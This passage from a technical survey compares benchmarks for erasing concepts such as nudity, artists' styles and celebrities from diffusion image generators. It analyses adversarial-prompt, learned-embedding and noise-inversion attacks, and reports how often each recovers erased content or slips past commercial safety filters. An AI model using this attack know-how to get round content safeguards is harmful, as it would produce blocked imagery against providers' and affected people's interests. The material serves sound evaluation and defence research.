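MACE seems the most robust, but a crashed test counts as finding no failure. Among the tests that ran, about 47% succeeded against MACE and 57% against UCE, which narrows the gap from 23 points to about 10. These figures are approximate. For MACE and Van Gogh, 60% of the tests succeeded although only 50% ran, perhaps because some scripts crashed after saving a few pictures.

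The same rule affects the results for individual targets. According to the paper's text, STACE found a failure in every case except Superman with MACE, but the detailed results also show no failures with UCE for either Mickey Mouse or Superman. All 20 of those UCE tests ran, whereas only six of the ten MACE tests for Superman did, so the absence of failures is stronger evidence for UCE.

Results can also change from one run to the next. For Picasso's style with ESD, four of the ten tests succeeded in the main results, but only one of ten did in a separate experiment with the same default starting idea. The success rate rose from 63% with no rounds of debate between agents to 68% with two, then fell to 62% with three. Chance alone could easily produce differences of this size.

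Fixed prompts at least give every method the same test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. That means checking the goals, the conditions, the definition of success and the way single attempts are combined. For example, if each picture independently has a 10% chance of showing the target, and one such picture is enough for success, about 65% of ten-picture tests will succeed. STACE keeps the number of attempts constant, but its agents design different tests for MACE and UCE, so a lower success rate could reflect a stronger method or weaker tests.

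Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, propose a solution for language models that combines fixed and adaptive tests. They start with a fixed set of prompts and estimate the difficulty of each one from the answers of nine reference models. The probability that model $m$ passes test $x$ is

$$\Pr(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - \beta_x)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $\beta_x$ is the test's difficulty. If the fixed prompts are too easy or too hard for a new model, an automatic search creates more suitable ones. The nine reference models then take the new tests too, which places them on the same scale of difficulty.

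Something similar might work for unlearning, with EMMA's prompts as the fixed set and STACE's agents writing additional tests. Researchers would have to run every new test on the same group of unlearned models. Including the base model would also help, because a test that the base model passes reveals little about unlearning.

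## Adversarial prompts as a benchmark

STACE's agents invent about ten tests per target. An older kind of test searches automatically for wording that brings the erased concept back. Four such attacks, all from 2023, now serve as tests of unlearning: UnlearnDiffAtk, P4D, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion.

The suites described so far mostly report averages, such as HUB's target proportion. An attack tests the worst case, whether any prompt can still produce the erased concept. If a model that was meant to unlearn Van Gogh's style still draws it for one prompt in a thousand, its average is almost perfect, but anyone who finds that prompt can keep using it.

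The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR). In general form,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{p \in S(x_i)} D(G(p))$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the starting prompts, $S(x_i)$ is the set of prompts that the attack tries for $x_i$, and $G$ is the unlearned model. $D$ is 1 if the detector finds the target in the picture and 0 if it doesn't. A lower ASR is better for the unlearning method. Trying more prompts can raise the ASR but not lower it, so with a perfect detector the ASR is a lower bound on the true worst case. The ASR also depends on the attack as much as on the model.

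### Four attacks, four kinds of test

*To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia et al., 2023) introduced UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that needs the weights of the unlearned model and a picture of the target. It keeps the original prompt and adds three to five tokens. P4D, the attack introduced in *Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang et al., 2023), compares the unlearned model with the unmodified one, so it needs the weights of both. Both attacks make new prompts for every model.

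*Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) prepares its prompts once, using only a text encoder such as CLIP's, and reuses them on every model. *MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) mainly aims to get past the filters of image services, and reports success rates of 83% on Midjourney and 90% on Leonardo.Ai with ten queries. Its project page, *MMA Diffusion*, offers 1,000 successful prompts as a test set.

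| Attack | Access | Prompts | Starting prompts | Search budget | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Unlearned model | New for each model | I2P, Van Gogh and object prompts | 40 steps | Detector finds the target |
| P4D | Unlearned and base models | New for each model | Prompts that work only on the base model | 3,000 steps | Any of three pictures shows the target |
| Ring-A-Bell | Text encoder | Reused | 95 nudity and 250 violence prompts from I2P | 3,000 rounds, once for all models | A single picture shows the target |
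| MMA-Diffusion | Open model, then reuse on closed services | Reused | Descriptions of NSFW pictures | None for users of the published set | NSFW picture that matches the description |

These differences have a large effect on the score. Against a model from which ESD has removed nudity, the ASR is 76% with UnlearnDiffAtk, 47% or 51% with the two variants of P4D, and 36% with Ring-A-Bell.

The choice of starting prompts can even reverse a ranking. Chin and colleagues select prompts separately for each model, keeping only those that are safe on the unlearned model and unsafe on the base model. This leaves 361 nudity prompts for ESD but only 204 for SLD-Max, SLD's strongest setting, because ESD blocked more of them. One variant of P4D then succeeds on 51% of ESD's prompts and 26% of SLD-Max's, which makes ESD look weaker. But ESD looked much harder to attack when Chin and colleagues tried the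 successful prompts on other models. Of the prompts found on ESD, 95% also worked on SLD-Max, while only 18% of those found on SLD-Max worked on ESD.

UnlearnDiffAtk takes about 26 minutes per I2P prompt on one A6000 graphics card, so running the 1,625 prompts that Zhang, Jia and colleagues use takes about 30 days per unlearned model. Reusing existing adversarial prompts takes only the time to generate the images, but those prompts are not adapted to the model under test.

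Not every attack benchmark covers unlearning. *JailbreakDiffBench* (2025), which tests other defences of diffusion models, leaves it to future work.

### What the attack adds

UnlearnDiffAtk's ASR includes starting prompts that succeed without any attack. Zhang, Jia and colleagues therefore split it into a pre-attack rate and the part that the attack adds. With ESD, 29 of the 142 nudity prompts produced nudity unmodified and 108 did after the attack, so 20 of the 76 percentage points did not come from the attack. The paper describes a higher pre-attack rate as a sign of robustness, but it must mean the opposite, since the model failed to block these prompts.

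Subtracting the pre-attack rate isn't enough either. For Van Gogh's style, the attack raises ESD's rate from 2% to 32% and UCE's from 62% to 94%. The increases are almost equal, but UCE had blocked only 38% of the prompts in the first place. If $r_0$ is the rate without an attack, the share of blocked prompts that the attack breaks is

$$\frac{\text{ASR} - r_0}{1 - r_0}$$

This gives 31% for ESD and 84% for UCE. The table applies the formula to UnlearnDiffAtk's 2023 results on models based on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The figures for objects are averages across church, parachute, tench (a fish) and garbage truck. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

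| Target | Method | Without attack | ASR | Blocked prompts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | ESD | 20 | 76 | 70 |
| Van Gogh's style | ESD | 2 | 32 | 31 |
| Van Gogh's style | FMN | 10 | 56 | 51 |
| Van Gogh's style | CA | 12 | 77 | 74 |
| Van Gogh's style | UCE | 62 | 94 | 84 |
| Four objects | ESD | 6 | 44 | 40 |
| Four objects | FMN | 45 | 99 | 97 |

ESD resists adversarial prompts best in every comparison here, although its ASR for objects ranges from 24% for the garbage truck to 60% for the church. With only 50 prompts per style or object, small differences mean little. CA's 77% can't be exact, because with one result for each of 50 prompts, the percentage must be even.

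The style scores also depend on how strict the detector is. A picture counts in the table only if the classifier ranks Van Gogh first among 129 styles. If he only has to be in the top three, ESD's rate is 16% without an attack and 76% with it. Zhang, Jia and colleagues argue that counting only the top choice is too restrictive. The looser rule does help with a classifier that often mislabels generated paintings, but it also makes false alarms more likely.

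For violence and illegal activity, the attack success rate is between 63% and 87% for ESD, FMN and SLD-Max. The attack may not account for all of this, because Q16 flags many I2P pictures even without one. In Hsu and colleagues' tests on a selected set of violence prompts, Q16 flagged 42% of ESD's pictures before any attack.

### Random words as a control

Zhang, Jia and colleagues tested how much of the increase comes from the search and how much from repeated attempts. They added random text to the nudity prompts for ESD, with the same budget of 40 attempts, and produced nudity for 58% of the prompts (82 of 142). Random text therefore accounts for 53 of the 79 prompts that UnlearnDiffAtk added. The search works better than random text, but by far less than the jump from 20% to 76% suggests.

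Changing only the random seed gave a success rate of 14%. This figure is an average over all attempts, so it isn't comparable with the others. Counting a prompt as broken if any of the 40 seeds worked would give a higher number and a fairer control.

P4D's controls vary more between models. Chin and colleagues inserted random words into the original prompts and compared the results with those of the P4D variant that inserts optimised words. The table shows the percentage of nudity prompts that succeeded.

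| Model | Random words | Shuffled prompt | P4D, same format |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14 | 11 | 47 |
| SLD-Max | 23 | 28 | 39 |
| SLD-Strong | 23 | 22 | 38 |
| Negative prompt | 18 | 11 | 20 |

The search clearly matters for ESD. For the model with a negative prompt, it beats random words by only two points, so most of that 20% probably reflects ordinary variation between prompts and pictures.

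### UnlearnCanvas under attack

For UnlearnCanvas, Zhang and colleagues ran UnlearnDiffAtk on the unlearned models from their main comparison, with five added tokens for both styles and objects. Unlearning accuracy (UA; higher is better) fell below 60% for all nine methods. UCE's UA dropped from over 90% to under 50%, and UA for SEOT and SHS also fell steeply.

The common threshold makes the methods look more alike than they are. Even without an attack, SEOT was below 60%, with a UA of 57% for styles and 23% for objects, and CA was at 61% and 47%. The attack changes the result more for UCE, which had one of the highest UAs in the main comparison but produces the target more than half the time under attack.

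Part of UCE's drop could be a detector effect. If an attack stops at its first success, it gets up to 40 chances per prompt. Suppose the detector wrongly finds the target in a share $f$ of pictures, independently each time. The attack then appears to succeed on

$$1 - (1 - f)^{40}$$

of the prompts even if the model never draws the target. A false-alarm rate of only 2% gives 55%. UCE's damaged models often draw the wrong thing, and the object classifier may give some of those pictures the target's label by accident. Checking the successful pictures with a second detector, or by eye, would show how often this happens.

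### The base model needs attacking too

An adversarial prompt may work on an unlearned model just because it expresses the concept more strongly. Ring-A-Bell's prompts often contain openly sexual words, and several online services blocked nearly all of them in their original form. Hsu and colleagues found that the prompts had a similar effect on unmodified Stable Diffusion, raising the share of pictures with nudity from 53% to 94% and the share that Q16 flagged for violence from 60% to 96%.

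Six-CD's removal formula corrects for this by comparing each method with the base model on the same prompts. The table gives the percentage of nudity or violence removed, calculated from Hsu and colleagues' results. A negative value means the content became more common.

| Method | Nudity, original prompts | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Violence, original prompts | Violence, Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
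| SLD-Max | 96 | 55 | 74 | 80 |
| Negative prompt | 92 | 63 | 54 | 17 |
| ESD | 76 | 62 | 30 | 44 |
| SLD-Medium | 42 | 2 | 44 | 21 |
| FMN | 28 | 27 | 17 | 17 |
| CA | −12 | 4 | −3 | −1 |

Under Ring-A-Bell, FMN's nudity rate rises from 38% to 68%, but the base model's rate rises too. FMN removes about the same share of the base model's nudity as before, so the attack hasn't exposed a new weakness. ESD's violence rate rises from 42% to 54%, yet it removes 44% of the base model's violence, up from 30%. The attack does expose weaknesses that the original prompts missed in SLD-Medium and the negative prompt, which lose most of their effect on at least one of the two concepts.

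The violence figures also depend on what Q16 detects. Hsu and colleagues found that the attack scored higher when they built it from prompts about blood alone than when they added firearms and robbery. For ESD, the scores were 66% and 54%, respectively. They attribute the gap to Q16 detecting blood easily.

### HUB's attack column

HUB also uses Ring-A-Bell, with 1,000 prompts per target, possibly to save computing time. At 26 minutes per prompt, UnlearnDiffAtk would need about 600 days on one GPU to produce that many prompts for all 33 targets, and would have to generate new prompts for each unlearning method.

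Moon and colleagues conclude from ASRs below 5% that every method is robust for celebrities. The base model's results make this much less impressive. The table shows the percentage of images containing the target for ordinary prompts and for Ring-A-Bell prompts.

| Category | Base model, ordinary | Base model, attack | ESD, ordinary | ESD, attack | UCE, ordinary | UCE, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
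| Celebrities | 62.8 | 43.7 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Styles | 63.8 | 33.9 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 36.3 | 20.6 |
| Characters | 68.3 | 39.3 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| NSFW | 64.7 | 79.6 | 34.3 | 47.6 | 60.3 | 78.0 |

In three of the four categories, the adversarial prompts are worse at producing the target than ordinary prompts, even on a model that has unlearned nothing. For styles and characters, all seven methods score lower under attack than without it. A worst case can't be better than the average, so the column doesn't measure a worst case in these categories. A low score there is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

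The original Ring-A-Bell attack by Hsu and colleagues starts from real I2P prompts. HUB's version, by Moon and colleagues, starts from random words and searches for a prompt whose CLIP embedding is close to that of the target's name. A prompt that matches "Taylor Swift" closely in the text encoder may still not give the U-Net enough information to generate her face. Ring-A-Bell also did poorly on Mickey Mouse and Superman in the STACE comparison, which suggests that it is weak on characters.

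The column is more informative where a method gets worse while the base model's rate falls. CA's rate for celebrities rises from 2.2% with ordinary prompts to 4.6% under attack. CA also did badly in other languages, so its removal probably depends heavily on how the prompt is worded.

NSFW is the only category in which the attack strengthens the prompts. UCE's rate of 78.0% is almost the same as the base model's 79.6%, which fits its poor result on ordinary NSFW prompts. MACE has the lowest rate, at 36.0%, but this may again be partly due to broken images.

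Moon and colleagues write that a prompt attack can check unlearning at the level of the model's parameters. That fairly describes UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D, which use the unlearned model's weights, but not Ring-A-Bell, which doesn't use them. UCE's results show how much this can matter. Its figure for characters is 2.0% in HUB, which uses Ring-A-Bell, but UnlearnDiffAtk has a success rate above 50% against it in UnlearnCanvas. The targets and base models also differ, so the attack may not explain the whole gap.

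### When the search fails

A failed search for adversarial prompts doesn't prove that the concept is gone. Chin and colleagues show this with SLD and negative prompts. They switched the protection off during the search and back on for the test, which raised the success rate of one P4D variant from 26% to 41% on SLD-Max's prompts and from 34% to 50% on SLD-Strong's. The protection during the test was the same in both cases, so the lower rates reflected a harder search and made the models look safer than they were.

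Chin and colleagues compare this with "obfuscated gradients", a known problem in research on image classifiers in which a defence hides the information an attack relies on without removing the weakness.

ESD's ASR also ranged from 67% to 76% depending on where UnlearnDiffAtk placed its added tokens. P4D succeeded on 51% to 59% of ESD's prompts at each of three prompt lengths, but on 78% when success at any of the three lengths counted. One run of one attack is therefore a poor measure of how much a more persistent attacker could recover.

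### When the attack supplies the concept

A successful attack might not prove that the concept survived, either. Like EMMA's long descriptions of styles, a long adversarial prompt may describe how to draw the target. Short additions can describe less. Five tokens from CLIP's vocabulary of about 49,000 carry at most 78 bits of information, far too little to specify a picture, but they can still point to a related concept that unlearning was not meant to remove. Attacks through embeddings or input pictures, which M-ErasureBench covers, can carry much more information.

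One control is to try the successful prompts on the base model. If a prompt merely describes nudity, the base model should draw nudity too. Only 47% of the prompts that worked on SLD-Strong also produced nudity on the base model. The rest seem to exploit something particular to the model with SLD, which a plain description wouldn't do. For ESD, 81% of the successful prompts also worked on the base model, and the control can't be used to distinguish which of those merely describe nudity and which recover the erased concept.

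Another check is to test the prompts on a model trained on fewer examples of the concept. Zhang, Jia and colleagues tried prompts found by attacking ESD on FMN models built from different versions of Stable Diffusion. The prompts produced nudity 82% of the time on version 1.4 but 39% on version 2.0, whose developers had filtered the training images. This suggests that the prompts rely on what the model has learned. But version 2.0 also has a different text encoder, which may weaken prompts tuned for the old one.

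The cleanest control would be a model that has the same architecture and text encoder but was never trained on the concept. Cho and colleagues trained such models on UnlearnCanvas with some styles left out. Running UnlearnDiffAtk on them would show the attack's success rate when there is nothing to recover. An invented effect such as "Warm Smear" would be a better target than Van Gogh, because Stable Diffusion had already been trained on his real paintings.

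### Methods trained against attacks

Receler and AdvUnlearn include adversarial prompts in their training, so they should do better on these tests. In HUB, Receler has the lowest ASR for styles (2.0%) and characters (0.9%). However, the attack is weak in both categories, and Receler also has the lowest rates there for ordinary prompts.

The NSFW results are a better test. Receler's rate rises from 27% with ordinary prompts to 39% under attack, and ESD's from 34% to 48%. Relative to the base model, Receler's removal falls from 58% to 51% and ESD's from 47% to 40%. Receler does better on both kinds of prompt, but the attack lowers removal by seven percentage points for each method. This doesn't show that Receler's adversarial training failed, because Receler trains against prompts tuned to its own weaknesses, while Ring-A-Bell uses the same prompts for every model.

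Training against optimised prompts also doesn't guarantee that a model will handle a plain synonym. In EraseBench, AdvUnlearn removed "cat" but still drew kittens.

AdvUnlearn and Receler also did the most damage to the styles of related painters in EraseBench. Training against many prompts near the target may make the model block everything in that region. A low ASR is therefore weak evidence of good unlearning without a retention score from the same model, since a model that can't draw any painter's style would resist every attack.

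## M-ErasureBench: inputs other than text

Receler and AdvUnlearn train against adversarial prompts, but Stable Diffusion also accepts other inputs. Someone who wants pictures of their own dog can load a learned embedding, a list of numbers that acts as an invented word. Picture-editing tools often start from noise recovered from an existing picture instead of random noise. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these two kinds of input can bring back erased concepts.

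A text-only suite can miss such failures because many unlearning methods mainly change how the model responds to text. UCE and ESD-x, for example, change only the cross-attention layers. They leave the rest of the U-Net unchanged, including layers that do much of the denoising that produces details such as fur or brushstrokes.

### Learned embeddings before the benchmark

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested seven erasure methods with textual inversion, a personalisation technique that fits an embedding to a few example pictures without changing the model's weights. They used six pictures per style, 25 per face and 30 per object.

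Averaged over the seven methods, a classifier recognised the target object in 10% of pictures when the prompt used the object's name and in 58% when it used the learned embedding. With the name on unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, the rate was 78%. For Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, the rate rose from 8% with the name to 66% with the embedding. Pham and colleagues infer that the methods act like input filters and leave the concept in the model.

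They also write that the attack fully circumvents all seven methods, which slightly overstates the result, because recognition of chain saws, churches and English springers stayed at or near zero with FMN. They note that models that resist the attack can also produce poor images in general.

In the nudity tests, the average count of exposed body parts rose from 26 to 171 with the embedding, but the original model had produced only about 100 on the same prompts without it. The embedding came from 382 pictures with exposed body parts, so adding it to every prompt probably worked as an explicit request for nudity.

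### Ten classes and three kinds of input

M-ErasureBench tests ESD, UCE and Receler on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The erasure targets are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures. Five short prompt templates with 30 random seeds each give 150 pictures per class. The original model's pictures for these prompts also serve as the reference pictures for the embeddings and the recovered noise.

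The text tests use the plain templates and Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts. For the second input type, Weng and colleagues learn an embedding from each reference picture and insert it into the templates. For the third, they recover the starting noise from each reference picture and generate images from that noise with one of four prompts: an empty prompt, "image", "object" or the target's name.

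The white-box tests take the embedding or noise from the unlearned model, while the black-box tests take it from the original model and use it on the unlearned one. Weng and colleagues call the black-box setting "gray-box" in their conference poster, which fits better, since the user has to know which base model the developer started from. Another black-box test adds slight noise to the reference pictures before learning the embeddings.

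The detector is GroundingDINO, which looks for objects that match a text label. The concept reproduction rate is the share of pictures in which it finds the target, so lower is better. The suite has no retention score.

### What came back

The table shows the concept reproduction rate in per cent. The original model scores 96.1% on plain prompts and 95.0% on adversarial ones.

| Input | Source of the embedding or noise | ESD | UCE | Receler |
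|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | – | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | – | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding | Unlearned model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Embedding | Original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Embedding, noisy references | Original model | 74.0 | 54.2 | 15.1 |
| Noise, empty prompt | Unlearned model | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Noise, empty prompt | Original model | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
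| Noise, target's name | Unlearned model | 57.5 | 91.2 | 59.7 |
| Noise, target's name | Original model | 39.5 | 34.7 | 28.0 |

Receler's adversarial training seems to help against embeddings as well as text. Embeddings learned on the original model bring back the erased concept no more often than plain prompts do, but embeddings learned on Receler's own model bring it back in 56% of images.

The averages hide large differences between classes. With embeddings from the original model, UCE's rate is 7% for airplanes and 92% for automobiles.

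In the white-box test, nearly all the differences between methods disappear when the model is given recovered noise and an empty prompt. The detector found the target in 93% to 95% of the generated pictures, compared with 96.1% of the reference pictures, so almost every recognisable reference picture produced another recognisable one.

UCE's rates with an empty prompt are also nearly the same whichever model the noise comes from, differing by at most 1.4 points in any class. UCE changes the response to particular words, so with an empty prompt its model probably behaves almost exactly like the original. The similarity confirms that the edit is confined to text, but it is little evidence of how well UCE does what it was designed to do.

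Weng and colleagues also recovered noise with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used it on the unlearned 1.4 models. This brought back the target more often than noise from the original 1.4 model for ESD (89.9%, up from 57.3%) and Receler (90.5%, up from 79.0%), but less often for UCE (78.1%, down from 95.2%). They describe the overall effect as an increase and suggest that noise from a different model lies outside the region where unlearning suppresses the concept, which wouldn't explain the fall for UCE.

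### Replacing part of the noise

Weng and colleagues propose a remedy called IRECE. During image generation, it uses cross-attention to find the regions that respond most to the target's name, and replaces them with fresh noise partway through. The table shows its effect when the input is recovered noise with an empty prompt, again as the concept reproduction rate in per cent.

| Method | Noise from unlearned model | With IRECE | Noise from original model | With IRECE |
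|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.9 | 35.1 | 57.3 | 29.0 |
| UCE | 94.9 | 54.5 | 95.2 | 54.7 |
| Receler | 94.4 | 42.2 | 79.0 | 37.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the white-box reduction as "up to 40%", but the rates fall by 40 to 58 percentage points. They remain higher than with plain prompts. The reduction is especially small for automobiles, where the white-box rate with UCE falls only from 98% to 82%.

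IRECE usually helps less when the prompt names the target. In the white-box test, it then lowers ESD's rate by only about 12 points. UCE is an exception in that test, as its rate falls by about 44 points, slightly more than with an empty prompt. Receler's white-box results for prompts that name the target are unreliable because its figures for frogs, horses and ships in the IRECE comparison are identical to UCE's.

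The white-box reductions may also matter little in practice, because a user who has the model's weights can switch IRECE off, as with SLD. IRECE therefore mainly suits companies that run the model on their own servers. The paper gives only examples as evidence that IRECE preserves picture quality, and it doesn't measure how IRECE affects pictures that never contained the target.

### Does the input supply the concept?

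Embeddings and recovered noise both come from pictures of the target, so they may carry the concept into a model that no longer has it. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the starting noise has $4 \times 64 \times 64 = 16{,}384$ numbers, as many as the compressed picture, so it has room for the whole picture. An embedding has only 768 numbers, but that could be enough to describe an airplane in terms of shapes and textures that the model can still generate.

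The clearest evidence for this objection comes from *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They recovered noise with an untrained U-Net with random weights, and it still reproduced recognisable pictures of Taylor Swift. *TINA* (2026), the earlier version of their work, had called a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists.

The new version adds a check on the path between picture and noise. If $z_0$ is the compressed picture and $z_t$ the same picture after the model's usual process has added noise up to step $t$, the expected squared length is

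$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_t\|^2 = \bar\alpha_t \|z_0\|^2 + (1 - \bar\alpha_t)\,D$$

where $D$ is 16,384 and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. With the random network, the length fell far below this value. Xiang and colleagues penalise such paths, and the three published reconstructions of Taylor Swift from the random network then failed the face detector.

Unlearned models still produced nudity in an average of 92% of cases across eight methods under the stricter test. Five text attacks never recovered any of three celebrities from STEREO, a method designed to resist attacks, but the noise test recovered them in 46% to 94% of cases.

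This is stronger evidence than M-ErasureBench provides, but a random network is a weak control because it can't draw anything. A model that draws faces well might reconstruct Taylor Swift's from suitable noise without having been trained on pictures of her. For churches, the test succeeds on 92% of pictures for both FMN and AdvUnlearn, although UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds on 98% for FMN and only 8% for AdvUnlearn. This could mean that both methods left the visual knowledge intact, or that the test hardly depends on it.

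In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) had asked whether the recovered noise is plausible. For nine methods, they took noise recovered from pictures of the erased concept and from ordinary COCO photographs, and measured how far each group's likelihoods lay from those of random noise. The erased concept's distance was at most 2.5 times that of the ordinary photographs, and many methods were close to the unmodified model.

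That comparison makes the recovered noise look fairly normal, but it doesn't measure how often the model would produce the concept from a random start. Almost all random starting points in 16,384 dimensions are about equally likely, so that frequency depends on the share of them that lead to the concept.

Rusanovsky and colleagues concede that recovering noise may seem "too powerful" for this purpose. To check this, they cut a church picture into small patches, shuffled them and tried to reproduce the result. The noise they recovered was less likely and the reproduction much worse, so the test depends somewhat on what the model has learned. But a picture of an unfamiliar object, unlike a shuffled picture, still has ordinary edges and textures.

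Pham and colleagues ran a more relevant control for embeddings. They trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving zeros out of the training data for one, and textual inversion reproduced zeros less well on that model. On Stable Diffusion, it also reproduced film characters less well when they were rare or absent in the training data than when they were common. Embeddings therefore seem to depend partly on what the model has already learned. But the evidence is a set of example pictures, with no rate to compare with the 91% for ESD in M-ErasureBench.

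As with adversarial prompts, the control that would settle the question is an otherwise identical model that never saw the concept in training. If $r_{\text{never}}$ is its reproduction rate, and $r_{\text{base}}$ and $r_{\text{unlearned}}$ are the rates for the original and unlearned models on the same type of input, a rough measure of what survived is

$$\frac{r_{\text{unlearned}} - r_{\text{never}}}{r_{\text{base}} - r_{\text{never}}}$$

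Suppose the original model scores 95% with learned embeddings and the unlearned one scores 91%. If a model that had never seen the concept scored 20%, about 95% of the original model's advantage over it would have survived unlearning. If that model scored 85%, the figure would be 60%, and if it scored 95%, the test could not measure unlearning.

M-ErasureBench doesn't include this control. It also doesn't report the original model's rates for embeddings or recovered noise, so neither $r_{\text{never}}$ nor $r_{\text{base}}$ is available. Cho and colleagues' models could provide the control for a few styles, but leaving dogs or automobiles out of the training data would be much harder because they appear in so many web pictures.

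The rates still matter to a company that wants to block certain pictures, wherever the concept comes from. Embeddings are probably the greater concern because they can put a person or character into new scenes, while recovered noise mostly reproduces a picture the user already has.

Two other audits look inside the model instead of testing more inputs. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) restored many erased objects and nudity, but few styles or characters, by adding feature patterns from the original model. They conclude that a concept's absence from the output doesn't establish its removal, although the added patterns also carry information about the target. In *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, Zhu (2026) measured how much the generation path has to change to reach the concept. This measure predicted how often the concept appeared in ordinary use (rank correlation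 −0.76). Zhu recommends using it alongside prompt attacks because each can miss weaknesses that the other finds.

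## Shared software, leaderboards and actual use of the suites

Two teams can test nudity removal on the same I2P prompts and get different results because they use different samplers, random seeds or NudeNet thresholds. Shared software can standardize these settings, which a shared dataset leaves open. The main attempt to do this is eval-unlearn, an open-source Python library that Mansi and colleagues presented in September 2026. It runs twelve unlearning methods and scores them with nine metrics.

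Five of the methods are new to this report. SSD weakens the weights that matter most to the target, and CoGFD is designed to remove combinations of concepts. SAFREE, TraSCE and Concept Steerers act while the model runs. The metrics include attack success rates for I2P, Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and P4D, as well as FID and the CLIP score. TIFA uses a vision-language model to answer questions about whether a picture matches its prompt. The last two, UA-IRA and ERR, combine measures of removal and retention.

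### One run, from settings to report

A user describes each run in a short configuration file. An example in Eval-Learn's *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard* (the project uses both names) removes nudity with ESD-u, sets the random seed to 42, and requests the I2P attack success rate and the CLIP score. The library checks the settings first, so a mistake stops the run before any weights load. It then trains the ESD model and computes the metrics one at a time, sending prompts to the unlearned model in batches and updating a running count from the images. It writes one report with the scores and another with both the scores and all the settings.

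Every method uses the same interface, which takes prompts and returns images, so the library can handle methods that change the weights and methods that act during generation in the same way. Other researchers can add methods and metrics without editing the core code, which Mansi and colleagues say UnlearnCanvas and HUB don't allow. They also pin each method to a specific version so that later updates can't change the results unnoticed.

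Logged settings make a comparison repeatable but not necessarily fair. Most defaults come from each method's own paper, and researchers tuned the methods for different targets and with different amounts of effort. Coverage is also uneven. According to Eval-Learn's *Concepts*, ERR works only for nudity, and UCE only for nudity, violence and dogs.

### The nudity leaderboard

The only published comparison covers nudity. All the methods use Stable Diffusion 1.4 except SLD, which uses its own safety-tuned variant. The table gives attack success rates, UA-IRA and TIFA as percentages. Lower values are better for attack success rates and FID, and higher values are better for the other metrics.

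| Method | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA | FID | CLIP score | UA-IRA | TIFA | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0 | 0 | 8 | 158 | 25.5 | 60 | 13 | 0.808 |
| MACE | 4 | 0 | 8 | 133 | 26.4 | 70 | 20 | 0.804 |
| SLD | 2 | 0 | 0 | 133 | 25.8 | 75 | 7 | 0.772 |
| UCE | 6 | 10 | 8 | 130 | 27.2 | 65 | 20 | 0.759 |
| AdvUnlearn | 6 | 0 | 25 | 126 | 25.8 | 60 | 7 | 0.746 |
| SAFREE | 16 | 10 | 33 | 134 | 26.3 | 55 | 40 | 0.719 |
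| SAeUron | 10 | 0 | 17 | 196 | 24.8 | 50 | 7 | 0.691 |
| CoGFD | 16 | 10 | 50 | 130 | 25.5 | 50 | 13 | 0.607 |
| ESD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 242 | 21.4 | 55 | 13 | 0.595 |
| CA | 20 | 20 | 50 | 127 | 26.1 | 55 | 7 | 0.491 |
| TraSCE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 231 | 16.7 | 30 | 0 | 0.488 |
| Concept Steerers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 237 | 15.6 | 60 | 7 | 0.423 |

ESD, TraSCE and Concept Steerers have perfect scores in all three attack columns, but they also have the worst FIDs and CLIP scores. Their images may be too damaged to show nudity or anything else. AdvUnlearn has the best FID, UCE the best CLIP score, SLD the best UA-IRA and SAFREE the best TIFA. SSD leads overall, although its only first places are ties in the I2P and Ring-A-Bell columns.

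Each method seems to have had only 10 Ring-A-Bell tests, 12 MMA tests and 50 I2P tests, since the reported rates are all multiples of 1/10, 1/12 and 1/50 respectively. A model that failed on a quarter of all Ring-A-Bell prompts would still have about a 6% chance of scoring zero in ten tests. Small samples probably also explain the high FIDs. CA, UCE and MACE have FIDs between 126 and 134 here, but had FIDs of about 13 to 14 in HUB, which used 30,000 captions.

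These differences mean little, as the MMA column shows. AdvUnlearn apparently failed three tests there and UCE one. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, which also uses MMA prompts and Stable Diffusion 1.4, reports the opposite order, with 0% for AdvUnlearn and 38% for UCE.

The leaderboard also has no row for the unmodified model, so readers can't calculate how much nudity each method removed. Adding that row would be easy. Eval-Learn's *Demos & Tutorials* describes a pass-through option called Free Run that scores any compatible model, including an unmodified one.

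### What the overall score rewards

Eval-Learn combines a safety score $S$ and a quality score $Q$:

$$\text{BenchScore}(\alpha) = \alpha S + (1 - \alpha) Q$$

One version sets $\alpha$ to 0.6 to favour safety and another sets it to 0.4 to favour quality. The ranking uses the average of the two, which simplifies to $(S + Q)/2$.

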